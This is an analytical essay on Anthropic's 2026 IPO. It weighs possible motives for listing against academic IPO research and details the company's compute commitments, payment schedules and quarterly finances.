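Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June, though it could have kept it secret. *Anthropic's confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026) interpreted the announcement as a signal that Anthropic intended to go public before OpenAI. It also mentioned speculation that an early Anthropic listing could reduce demand for shares in OpenAI, its less profitable rival. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed its own draft about a week later.

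OpenAI soon fell behind in the race to list. On August 19 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that it "will be a public company in 2027," if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing CNBC, reported that she thought Anthropic might list first, in September, and told staff that this was fine because OpenAI could run its own race. On September 11 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). These remarks are weak evidence that the order of listing did not matter, since a company that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to say it doesn't.

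*Why European firms go public?* (Bancel and Mittoo, 2007) describes a model by the economists Maksimovic and Pichler in which a company lists early to raise money and expand before its competitors do, but has to reveal information that those competitors can use. Anthropic's prospectus showed OpenAI how much compute Anthropic had ordered and how quickly its revenue was growing, before OpenAI had to publish anything comparable.

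Bancel and Mittoo tested this and other theories by surveying the finance chiefs of 78 companies in 12 European countries. 83 percent of them agreed that an IPO advertises the company and improves its image, and those at technology companies cared more than others about visibility and prestige. Few thought going public had forced them to give away crucial information. Bancel and Mittoo judged the support for the model to be moderate. Only 4.3 percent of the companies they contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

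On this theory, the race and the need for compute are hard to separate, because expanding early mostly means ordering chips and data centers before a rival AI company does. In June, The Week's *OpenAI* (2026) raised the question of whether investors had enough money for three giant AI listings. If investors had set aside a limited sum for AI shares, the first company to sell would get more of it, and later sellers would have less to spend on compute.

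If Anthropic had wanted only the prestige of listing before OpenAI, it would probably have acted differently, since an offering of a few billion dollars would have been enough and it had little reason to postpone the sale from October to November. The timing is still consistent with a race. Anthropic postponed only after Friar and Altman had spoken, when waiting a few weeks no longer risked losing first place. Altman had given Anthropic only until the end of December, so a company determined to be first still had reason to list that autumn. But the advisers' wish to show investors the third-quarter results explains the delay equally well.

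In June, Axios cautioned against putting too much weight on which company went public first. It argued that Wall Street already knew both companies well and that most large institutions would end up owning shares in all the big AI companies. It also expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, so investors could compare the two. That last argument no longer held after OpenAI postponed its offering. In November, investors who wanted shares in a company that mainly develops frontier models could buy Anthropic's but had to wait for OpenAI's. This gave Anthropic an advantage, though nobody has measured how much it was worth.

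### Selling while investors were eager

SpaceX's June offering showed how much money investors would put into a single IPO. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*, newly listed companies in the United States had raised $160.6 billion by August 19, about half of it from SpaceX's IPO. The full-year record was $195.2 billion, set in 2021. But SpaceX's shares fell quickly after an initial rise that valued the company at $1.8 trillion. Ma, citing the New York Times, wrote that SpaceX's IPO was a top consideration when OpenAI leaned toward delay in June.

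OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains frontier models and needs compute to do so. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in one round and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two. Anthropic went public that year but OpenAI waited, so a large compute bill alone did not force an AI company to list.

The price each company could expect may explain the difference. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, about 17 percent above OpenAI's in March. In September investors expected Anthropic to list at about twice its May valuation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported that Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue while OpenAI's losses widened. Garfinkle had heard that existing OpenAI shares were in less demand among private buyers.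 Anthropic had more to gain from selling in 2026 than OpenAI, which stood to gain more by waiting for better results.

Altman's stated reason, that a listing would make it harder to put safety before shareholders' interests, does not separate the companies so clearly. Ma reported that the day after Altman's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Altman may have been sincere, but concern about safety did not by itself stop Anthropic from going ahead with its IPO.

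According to iNews24, Friar described an IPO as just another fundraising and said the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. By that reasoning, a company lists when it needs cash, which is close to the compute explanation. But Anthropic also had a large reserve and did not wait to list.

Several studies have found that companies time their IPOs to market conditions. *Why Do Companies Go Public?*, published by Pagano, Panetta and Zingales in 1998, compared Italian companies that listed with similar companies that stayed private, covering 69 IPOs between 1982 and 1992. A company was more likely to list when investors were paying high prices for other companies in its industry, relative to the accounting value of their assets. For *Initial Public Offerings* (2006), Brau and Fawcett surveyed 336 American finance chiefs whose companies had gone public, withdrawn an offering or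 chosen to stay private. These executives timed IPOs by the state of the overall market. In a 2006 statement from his university, BYU, Brau added that companies backed by venture capital were more aggressive about timing. Anthropic has private backers and is in a sought-after industry, so the findings of both studies suggest that it would list when prices are high.

What companies do with the money gives another way to look for timing. A company that sells shares because it has projects to pay for should spend the proceeds, and one that sells because its shares are expensive may have nothing in particular to spend them on. Kim and Weisbach (2005), in *Motivations for Public Equity Offers*, examined 16,958 IPOs in 38 countries between 1990 and 2003, and the version that Kim and Weisbach published in 2008 covers 17,226. They estimated how a company's spending and cash changed with each extra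 dollar it raised, after allowing for its size, its country, the year and its other sources of funds. The 2005 version gives these figures:

| Change for each extra dollar raised in the IPO | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 18.8 cents | 84.8 cents |
| Capital expenditure (buildings and equipment) | 7.3 cents | 14.3 cents |
| Cash held | 106.7 cents | 88.8 cents |

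Kim and Weisbach estimated each line separately, so the columns add up to more than a dollar, and they cautioned against taking the cash figures literally. Companies generally keep most of the money at first and spend more of it on research over time. Kim and Weisbach concluded that both investment and timing motivate public offerings.

For Anthropic, the research line mostly supports the compute explanation, because AI companies usually record the compute they use to develop models as a research cost. The cash line is ambiguous. If Anthropic still holds most of the IPO money a year from now, it may have sold shares because they were expensive, or it may be saving for leases that have not yet begun. Applying the study to Anthropic also requires a large extrapolation, because the typical company in Kim and Weisbach's calculation raised $24 million, while Anthropic's public and private sales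 in November together raised about 5,000 times as much.

Timing is hard to test as a motive because it can explain almost any date. A company that lists when prices are rising can be said to be taking advantage of them, and one that lists when prices are falling can be said to be selling before they fall further. Anthropic listed after its expected valuation had fallen, so it did not list at the best time. It increased the number of shares at the last minute in response to demand, but it had already decided to list by then, so demand explains the size of the IPO better than it explains the decision to list.

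High share prices also help a company raise money for compute. A need for money over the next several years and a good price in 2026 would together give Anthropic a reason to list that year, though either alone might not have been enough.

### Employees and early investors

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $19 billion at the May valuation. Few private buyers could buy a stake that large, but on a stock exchange he could sell it in small pieces over several years.

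The Italian study is the main academic support for this motive. According to Bancel and Mittoo, it found that companies listed mainly to adjust their debts and to let their owners and managers sell shares. Kim and Weisbach report that 49 percent of the offerings in that sample consisted entirely of existing shares. If Anthropic had followed the Italian pattern, its insiders would have sold heavily, and the company would have used much of the money it raised for itself to reduce debt.

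Existing holders supplied only about 2 percent of the shares in Anthropic's public offering, whereas existing shares brought in about 21 percent of IPO proceeds in Kim and Weisbach's worldwide sample. Kim and Weisbach also doubted that results from 69 Italian companies applied elsewhere. Those companies were much older and more profitable than American companies that list, so they had less need of new money.

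Holders who kept their shares in November may still have wanted the listing so that they could sell later. But Anthropic could have let them do so without raising money, because American exchanges allow a company to list its existing shares directly. If it had been acting mainly for its employees and backers, it would not have needed to sell more than $100 billion of new shares.

The wish to sell shares better explains why Anthropic chose the stock market over another private round. A private round would have raised cash for compute but would not have given existing shareholders a lasting market for their shares. Those shareholders probably exerted some pressure, though it is hard to say how much. Garfinkle described private competition for existing Anthropic shares as "rabid", so people who wanted to sell modest amounts could already find buyers. Anthropic was also only five years old, and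 venture capital funds commonly have about ten years to return money to their own investors.

Shares that employees can sell are also a better form of pay, and a company that pays more in shares has more cash left for chips. The saving would be small in Anthropic's case, since its personnel costs for the whole first half of 2026 equaled about seven weeks of compute at the second-quarter rate. The effect on keeping staff could matter more, but it could help or hurt, since some employees stay for shares that are rising in value and others leave once they have sold them.

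### Shares as a means of payment

The finance chiefs in Brau and Fawcett's survey ranked acquisitions as the most important reason to go public. A listed company can pay for another business with its own shares, which have a market price and which the seller can exchange for cash. BYU's statement cites Yahoo, which bought Broadcast.com in 1999 for a reported $5.7 billion in stock.

*Going Public to Acquire*, a 2006 preliminary draft by Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani, examines 793 American IPOs between 1994 and 2004 that each raised at least $100 million. About 38 percent of the companies made an acquisition in the year of the IPO, and 84 percent had made at least one by the end of the fourth year after it. Over roughly five years, the companies spent more on acquisitions than on research and capital expenditure combined.

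This seems to contradict Kim and Weisbach, who found that spending on acquisitions rose by less than 4 cents over three years for each extra dollar raised. Part of the explanation is that Kim and Weisbach counted only cash acquisitions, while Celikyurt and colleagues also counted those paid for in shares. A company can therefore make many acquisitions after an IPO without using much of the IPO money. Both samples include the internet bubble. Celikyurt and colleagues also pointed out that Brau and Fawcett's survey covered only companies that listed between 2000 and 2002, when inflated share prices may have made executives unusually keen to buy other companies.

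These studies suggest that Anthropic will make several acquisitions before 2030, some of them large and many paid for in shares. So far the evidence for this motive comes from what other companies have done and from outside predictions, such as Forrester's. Brau and Fawcett found the motive stronger among smaller companies, for which a listing makes more difference to whether sellers will accept their shares. A company valued at nearly $1 trillion can probably persuade some sellers to take its shares while it is still private.

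The wish to pay with shares also doesn't explain why Anthropic would sell a record number of them for cash. Paying with shares could still help meet the need for compute, for example if Anthropic used them to buy a chip designer or a data-center developer instead of signing another lease.

### Companies that list although private money is available

The older research covers a period when private investors had much less money to offer, so a company that needed a large sum often had few alternatives to an IPO. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2024) uses more recent American data, from the loan records that large banks submit to the Federal Reserve. It follows more than 98,000 private companies from 2012 to 2022, and 318 of them went public.

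Companies that invested heavily relative to their size were more likely to list. An increase of one standard deviation in investment, a typical difference between companies in the sample, raised the likelihood by almost 50 percent. Less profitable companies were also more likely to go public, and heavy investment made the most difference among them. This is the reverse of the Italian result, and it fits Anthropic fairly well, since the company has an operating loss and very large plans for compute.

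Almazan and colleagues then compared each newly listed company with three similar ones that had stayed private. The listed companies' capital expenditure grew by 40 percent and their total assets by 50 percent relative to the others. Growing companies might have expanded anyway, so they also compared companies that completed a planned IPO with companies that withdrew one, using stock market swings unrelated to the individual company. The results were similar.

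Their findings on companies with venture capital bear most directly on Anthropic. The need for funds mattered more in these companies' decisions to list than in other companies', even though they have better access to private money. They suggest this is because such businesses are hard to value, and daily trading gives lenders and investors information they could not otherwise get. Anthropic's success in raising private money is therefore compatible with a listing meant mainly to raise more.

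A listing also made it easier to borrow. The companies in the study dealt with more banks after their IPOs, and their interest rates, adjusted for differences in risk, fell by almost 0.45 percentage points. On a debt of $42 billion, the size of Anthropic's Broadcom notes, that reduction would save about $190 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every three days in the second quarter, so for a company with commitments this large, a wider choice of lenders would be worth far more than the lower rate.

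## How much compute Anthropic must pay for, and when

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic put its signed purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and the buildings and power it requires. Anthropic owes some of that money whether or not it uses the capacity. Some depends on unfinished data centers, and some comes from contracts that either side can end with three months' notice. The terms and dates matter as much as the total, because even a large total puts little pressure on a company if most of it is distant or optional.

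Anthropic signed most of these contracts in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) uses balances in the October prospectus to show how much the commitments grew between the end of 2025 and June 30, 2026. Fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. The Google cloud agreement dates from March, the month of the first IPO reports, and the Amazon agreement from April. Anthropic's executives were therefore discussing an IPO at about the time they negotiated contracts far larger than the deals the press knew about. This timing makes it more likely that compute was part of those discussions, although Anthropic had hired its IPO lawyers earlier.

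*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses the October prospectus to set out the terms of the largest contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) updates the terms of the cloud contracts from the November 2 amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Payment without use | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
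| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May or June 2033 | Yes | The same, plus any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Monthly charge until either side cancels | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
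| Google and others (TPU chips) | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment | Depends on deployment conditions |

### Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay the difference if it spends less than an agreed minimum, with some adjustments and exceptions. The industry calls this payment a true-up. For example, a customer that agrees to spend at least $10 billion but uses only $7 billion of capacity would owe the other $3 billion. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft also sets a minimum payment regardless of use.

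The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Neither a fall in demand for Claude nor a cheaper supplier would let Anthropic leave the contracts. Sean spread each minimum evenly over its contract and got about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, roughly $34 billion a year in total.

Anthropic's payments may be uneven because the cloud companies can't charge for capacity until they deliver it. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If Microsoft falls behind on Anthropic's share, Anthropic can cancel the undelivered part, but it then has to find that compute elsewhere.

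A minimum can also be well below what Anthropic expects to spend. Zinner recalled an earlier report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google's cloud over five years, or $40 billion a year, but could not tell whether that report and the prospectus covered the same agreements. If they did, Anthropic may plan to spend the $200 billion but owe only the smaller amount in the prospectus if its plans failed.

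Microsoft's minimum is one and a half times the $30 billion purchase that the companies announced in November 2025. Parekh still gave the figure as $31 billion when he summarized a draft of the prospectus on October 21. The draft may have used older figures, or Anthropic may have enlarged the order during the autumn, as it did with Google, whose minimum rose from $114.5 billion.

### Capacity from SpaceX

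SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic through its AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI. Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. That is more than its average yearly minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

Unlike the cloud contracts, the two SpaceX agreements let Anthropic leave for any reason after an initial period. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic can give notice on one from January 2027 and leave by early April, and can give notice on the other from March and leave by the end of May.

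If Anthropic ended both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $25 billion from October 2026 through May 2027, even at the full monthly rate. It had probably paid about $6 billion before October, based on the $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's June prospectus. On those assumptions, Anthropic would never owe roughly $90 billion of the $120.5 billion.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", as Cape Fear Advisors recounted. The short notice period therefore does not show that Anthropic was being cautious. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either company could have left the deal by early November 2026. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic could pay at most $45 billion under those terms. By October, Anthropic had agreed to more than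 double the monthly charge and accepted a first exit date five months later, giving up some flexibility to get more chips.

SpaceX can cancel too. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that the SpaceX capacity could end before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives. Anthropic could legally stop paying SpaceX in the spring of 2027, but unless demand for Claude had fallen, it would have to turn customers away or use less compute for research.

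### Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031

Anthropic has also committed to buying capacity on Google's TPU chips from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much capacity the providers deliver, its price, how Anthropic deploys it and whether certain deployment conditions hold. Although Anthropic has signed the agreement, these conditions make the estimate closer to a plan than to a fixed debt.

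According to Zinner, Anthropic left this estimate out of the table of contractual commitments in its October prospectus. Sean reported that the November 2 amendment still left it out of the table. Coverage of the two November totals, $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion, gives no sign that Anthropic added it back. If both totals exclude it, Anthropic's plans and obligations total between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

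InterCapital also described an April agreement for Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 through 2031. The dates overlap with those of the larger estimate, and both figures may include the same chips, so adding them together could count some capacity twice.

### Smaller suppliers

Anthropic has also ordered compute from companies much smaller than Google or Amazon. Parekh's list from the October draft included up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two companies that rent out AI chips. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, is to receive about $11.6 billion over seven years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, also by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a multi-year deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, and a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky from the data-center company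 TeraWulf, which is to deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Some of these suppliers must raise a lot of money before they can deliver. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Nscale filed for its own IPO in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). If a supplier like Nscale cannot finance its buildings, Anthropic may never receive the capacity or have to pay for it.

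Akamai's contract also shows why Anthropic's total is hard to calculate from named deals. Akamai disclosed the contract in its own filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

### Anthropic Direct

When Anthropic rents from Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company supplies both the chips and the building. Under a newer program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic arranges them separately. Partners find the land, power and buildings for the data centers and then run the sites, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic leases the compute inside. Anthropic expects the program to supply a growing share of its compute and reduce its dependence on cloud companies that also compete with it.

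Anthropic commits to data center buildings before it commits to the AI chips, or accelerators, that go in them. In the prospectus, it says it aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It generally orders compute 12 to 18 months before it is available, according to Global Data Center Hub. Because Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, it can commit to a building before choosing which chips to install.

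This order of decisions leaves Anthropic some room to change its plans. Chips usually account for most of the cost of an AI data center, so if demand fell short, Anthropic could save a lot by not ordering them. It would still owe rent on the empty building and might also have to pay for power.

Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Forlini puts the rent under Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, which matches the equipment lease that Franzen described. Broadcom's leases also run five years, so most or all of this rent is probably owed to Broadcom. The subsidiary owes the rent quarterly, but it can cover up to $42 billion with the Broadcom notes instead of cash. If the whole $125.2 billion is owed to Broadcom, the notes can postpone about a third of it. Rijo found that the interest rate on new notes rises from 9 to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a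 breach period.

Forlini dated the first agreements under the program to around September 30, 2026. That looks too late, because Broadcom's note agreement took effect on March 31, and Global Data Center Hub reported that the first site was already operating by the October filing. September 30 was the end of Anthropic's third quarter, so it may be the date of the figures rather than of the agreements.

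Anthropic Direct very probably overlaps with the $50 billion Fluidstack plan of November 2025, although accounts of the filing do not connect the two. Anthropic named Fluidstack USA I Inc. in the prospectus as a provider of data-center development and operations. Augment's June report, *Anthropic's S-1*, placed data centers for leased Google chips in Louisiana, Indiana, and the two states named in the 2025 plan, Texas and New York. Adding the $50 billion to the totals in the prospectus is therefore likely to count many of the same buildings twice.

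Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its landlords, developers and chip lessors were paying for almost all of the construction, so Anthropic probably did not need the IPO to cover building costs in 2026. Global Data Center Hub expected the builders to treat the listing as a test of whether Anthropic is a reliable tenant, although they had already signed hundreds of billions of dollars of leases with it while it was private.

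Some of the power and data-center contracts last for 20 years, with rents that rise annually. If the rent rose by a hypothetical 3 percent a year, it would be about 75 percent higher in the last year than in the first. Some of these contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the compute. Anthropic also pays for the natural gas that generates electricity at some sites, with no cap on the price. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. The chips in these buildings will likely need replacing several times before the power contracts end, and no current total includes the new leases or purchases this will require.

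### The payment schedule

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which draws on the November 10 amendment, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion before December 31, 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, $380.9 billion remains for October 2027 through December 2030. That averages about $117 billion a year over the 39 months.

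| Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

The yearly bill therefore rises by about two-thirds after the first year, probably gradually. In Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the November 2 amendment, long-term purchase commitments, excluding leases that have not yet started, rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. If the total follows a similar path, Anthropic will pay less than $117 billion in 2028 and more than that in 2029 or 2030.

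Anthropic's plans for new capacity are consistent with rising compute costs. Parekh put the company's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and its planned totals at 5 gigawatts for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and over 15 for 2028. Construction delays would postpone some of the payments.

The average after 2030 is low because most of Anthropic's chip and cloud contracts will have ended by the mid-2030s, leaving mainly long leases on buildings and power. It does not mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute. If the company is still training and selling frontier models then, it will have signed new chip contracts long before.

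Anthropic may also spend more than the first-year figure. When that figure was still $69.8 billion, Cape Fear Advisors counted about $45.8 billion of it as long-term commitments and $4.3 billion as conditional ones. If the remaining $20 billion or so is for SpaceX, it covers roughly six months at SpaceX's full charge, or until about the earliest exit dates. Keeping the SpaceX chips through September 2027 would then add as much as $17 billion, and capacity that Anthropic rents from others at short notice would add more.

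These dates favor the view that Anthropic went public to raise money ahead of its compute bills. The heaviest bills begin about a year after the IPO, so a delay of several months would not have caused Anthropic to miss them. But the $70.7 billion due in the first year is more than Anthropic raised in Series H, its largest private round. Whether it needed shareholders' money to cover the difference depends on how much customers pay.

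### Why published totals differ

Anthropic left the total for its compute obligations blank in the October 26 prospectus and didn't fill it in until a week later. Until then, reporters had to use drafts or choose among several partly overlapping figures, which Global Data Center Hub warned against simply adding together.

In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted deals that Anthropic had signed, many of them to meet unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Reuters' figure of $518 billion, from a draft prospectus that month, probably covers much the same contracts. Parekh's $750 billion in October included up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation.

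Reports disagree about what the $417 billion in the October prospectus covers. Hoffman and colleagues described it as future compute and infrastructure leases, while Forlini wrote that Anthropic had signed for it with various providers on December 31, 2025. That date cannot be right if Global Data Center Hub's figures are correct, because they put purchase commitments and unstarted leases at only about $105 billion combined at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably signed these agreements later. Forlini added the $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity to the $417 billion to reach her range.

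| Total | Date and basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | October 26 prospectus | Future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman and colleagues |
| $475 billion | Unclear | Matches none of the measures described here |
| $517 billion to $518 billion | September deal count and draft prospectus | Compute deals signed over 11 months (The Information); cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations (Reuters) |
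| $542 billion to $567 billion | October 26 prospectus | The $417 billion plus the TPU estimate for 2028 to 2031 (Forlini) |
| $750 billion | October draft | Cloud and chip contracts, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation (Parekh) |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 amendment | Purchases and leases signed by then, including those signed after September 30 (Rijo) |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | The same measure, updated (EconoTimes) |

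Mowshowitz and others gave a figure of roughly $800 billion in late October. Adding the June balances of purchases and leases to the $245 billion of new or amended agreements that followed gives a similar total, $832 billion, though some of that may be double counting.

The headline totals for Anthropic's commitments rose by more than $380 billion between September and mid-November, partly because the commitments grew and partly because the later totals cover more kinds of contract. Unstarted leases alone rose from $321.4 billion at the end of June to $451.2 billion at the end of September. Only the two November totals can be compared directly, and they differ by $5.5 billion.

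AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) used a narrower measure. It counted $671.5 billion of Anthropic's contracts for computing power at face value, with capped contracts at their maximum. It counted data-center leases separately because tenants often resell leased space as cloud capacity, so including both could count the same capacity twice. This total is better than the wider $900.9 billion for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, for which AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion, but it understates what Anthropic has promised to pay because it leaves out rent on the buildings.

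### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

AIStockWire classified $441.7 billion of Anthropic's compute contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The three cloud minimums make up $276.2 billion of the non-cancelable amount. The other $165.5 billion is probably mostly chip leases, since Parekh's October list gave a similar figure, more than $160 billion, for TPUs through Broadcom.

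The November 2 amendment divides the obligations differently. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was conditional or terminable, which leaves about $682 billion. That is much more than AIStockWire's non-cancelable amount, partly because it includes data-center leases. The amount Anthropic cannot easily get out of is therefore probably between $440 billion and $680 billion. It could be somewhat lower if the total includes SpaceX payments due after the earliest date that contract can be ended, and fuel costs could raise it.

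Many of the conditions are outside Anthropic's control. For example, a lease may depend on the landlord obtaining financing or permits. Anthropic owes nothing if the landlord fails to get them, but otherwise it may have to pay even if it no longer wants the space. Anthropic therefore probably could not choose to cut the whole $213.8 billion in a bad year.

Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount to fall due by September 2027, about 6 percent of the first year's bill. The other $209.5 billion falls due later, when the yearly bill is much higher. In the extreme case where all of that was due before the end of 2030 and Anthropic avoided all of it, about $171 billion would remain for the 39 months from October 2027, or roughly $53 billion a year. Some of the conditional leases almost certainly run past 2030, so the actual minimum for that period is probably higher, unless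 the schedule also includes SpaceX charges that Anthropic could cancel.

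## Whether revenue can pay for the compute

Anthropic's contracts require it to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and the yearly bill rises after that. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Whether revenue can cover the bill depends on how fast it grows and what share of it goes to compute, both of which changed a great deal from quarter to quarter in 2026.

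### Results by quarter

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 132% | About $3.4 billion | 71% | Loss of about $1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | About $5.6 billion | 48% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | About $9.8 billion | 58% | Loss of $567 million |

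Rijo took the second- and third-quarter results from the November 2 amendment. The first-quarter results are Anthropic's first-half totals minus the second quarter. The compute shares for the second and third quarters come from Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), a short article on an Indian business site. The first-quarter share is an estimate from Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note from the data firm PitchBook, published in June before the company's accounts were public. The accounts later implied the same figure.

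At the end of 2025 Anthropic was still spending much more on compute than it earned in revenue. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) gives two figures for its revenue per dollar of compute spending in the last quarter of that year, 67 cents and 69 cents. Either figure implies that it spent about $3 billion on compute that quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 revenue more than doubled, while compute spending rose by only about an eighth. In the second quarter both grew quickly, but revenue grew faster, and Anthropic made its first operating profit. In the third quarter compute spending grew by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent.

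This sequence may mean that Anthropic sold more and more from the capacity it had, then ran short and had to buy a lot at once. Before the second quarter ended, the company projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. According to Augment, it also warned investors that later quarters might not stay profitable as compute commitments came due. Anthropic beat both projections but was not profitable in the following quarter.

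### Why the third quarter ended in a loss

Operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' charitable donations.

The donation charge used no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have had a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, almost exactly its second-quarter margin. If the second quarter also included some charitable charges, this comparison makes the third quarter look slightly better than it should.

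The $5.0 billion is harder to interpret because it is the full price of the short-term compute. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, described it as a charge Anthropic took because higher-than-expected demand forced it to buy hardware at a premium. But Anthropic would have had to pay something for that capacity under any contract, so only the premium is an extra cost. Anthropic said the premium was significant but gave no figure. (Deutscher's article also gives the operating loss as $536 million, apparently a misprint.)

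If short-term compute cost 25 percent more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, Anthropic would have paid $4.0 billion under the long contract and made a profit of $433 million. Any premium above about 13 percent would account for the entire loss. Either the premium or the donation charge could therefore have turned the quarter's profit into a loss on its own, and neither suggests that revenue from customers had stopped covering the cost of serving them.

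Some of the expensive compute probably came from SpaceX. Rolfes expected Anthropic to start paying SpaceX's full price of $1.25 billion a month in July, after an initial discount, for a total of $3.75 billion that quarter. He had said that the second quarter's improvement was structural if Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue kept falling in the third quarter at full prices, and a result of timing if it rose again.

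The cost per dollar of revenue fell by 23 cents in the second quarter and rose by 10 cents in the third, so Anthropic kept more than half of the gain. Rolfes had allowed for roughly this outcome, arguing that even if half of the improvement came from SpaceX's discount, the rest reflected fuller use of the chips and more efficient models.

Anthropic's business was still growing, but Nolan reported that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. Adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Both measures leave out share-based pay and charitable contributions. Makhana Mornings put operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.57 billion, which leaves about $2.6 billion for the third quarter.

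### Compute for customers and compute for research

Reports on the October prospectus give different figures for compute costs in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reported $8.945 billion, which is 55 percent of first-half revenue. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reported $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The total is $12.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue.

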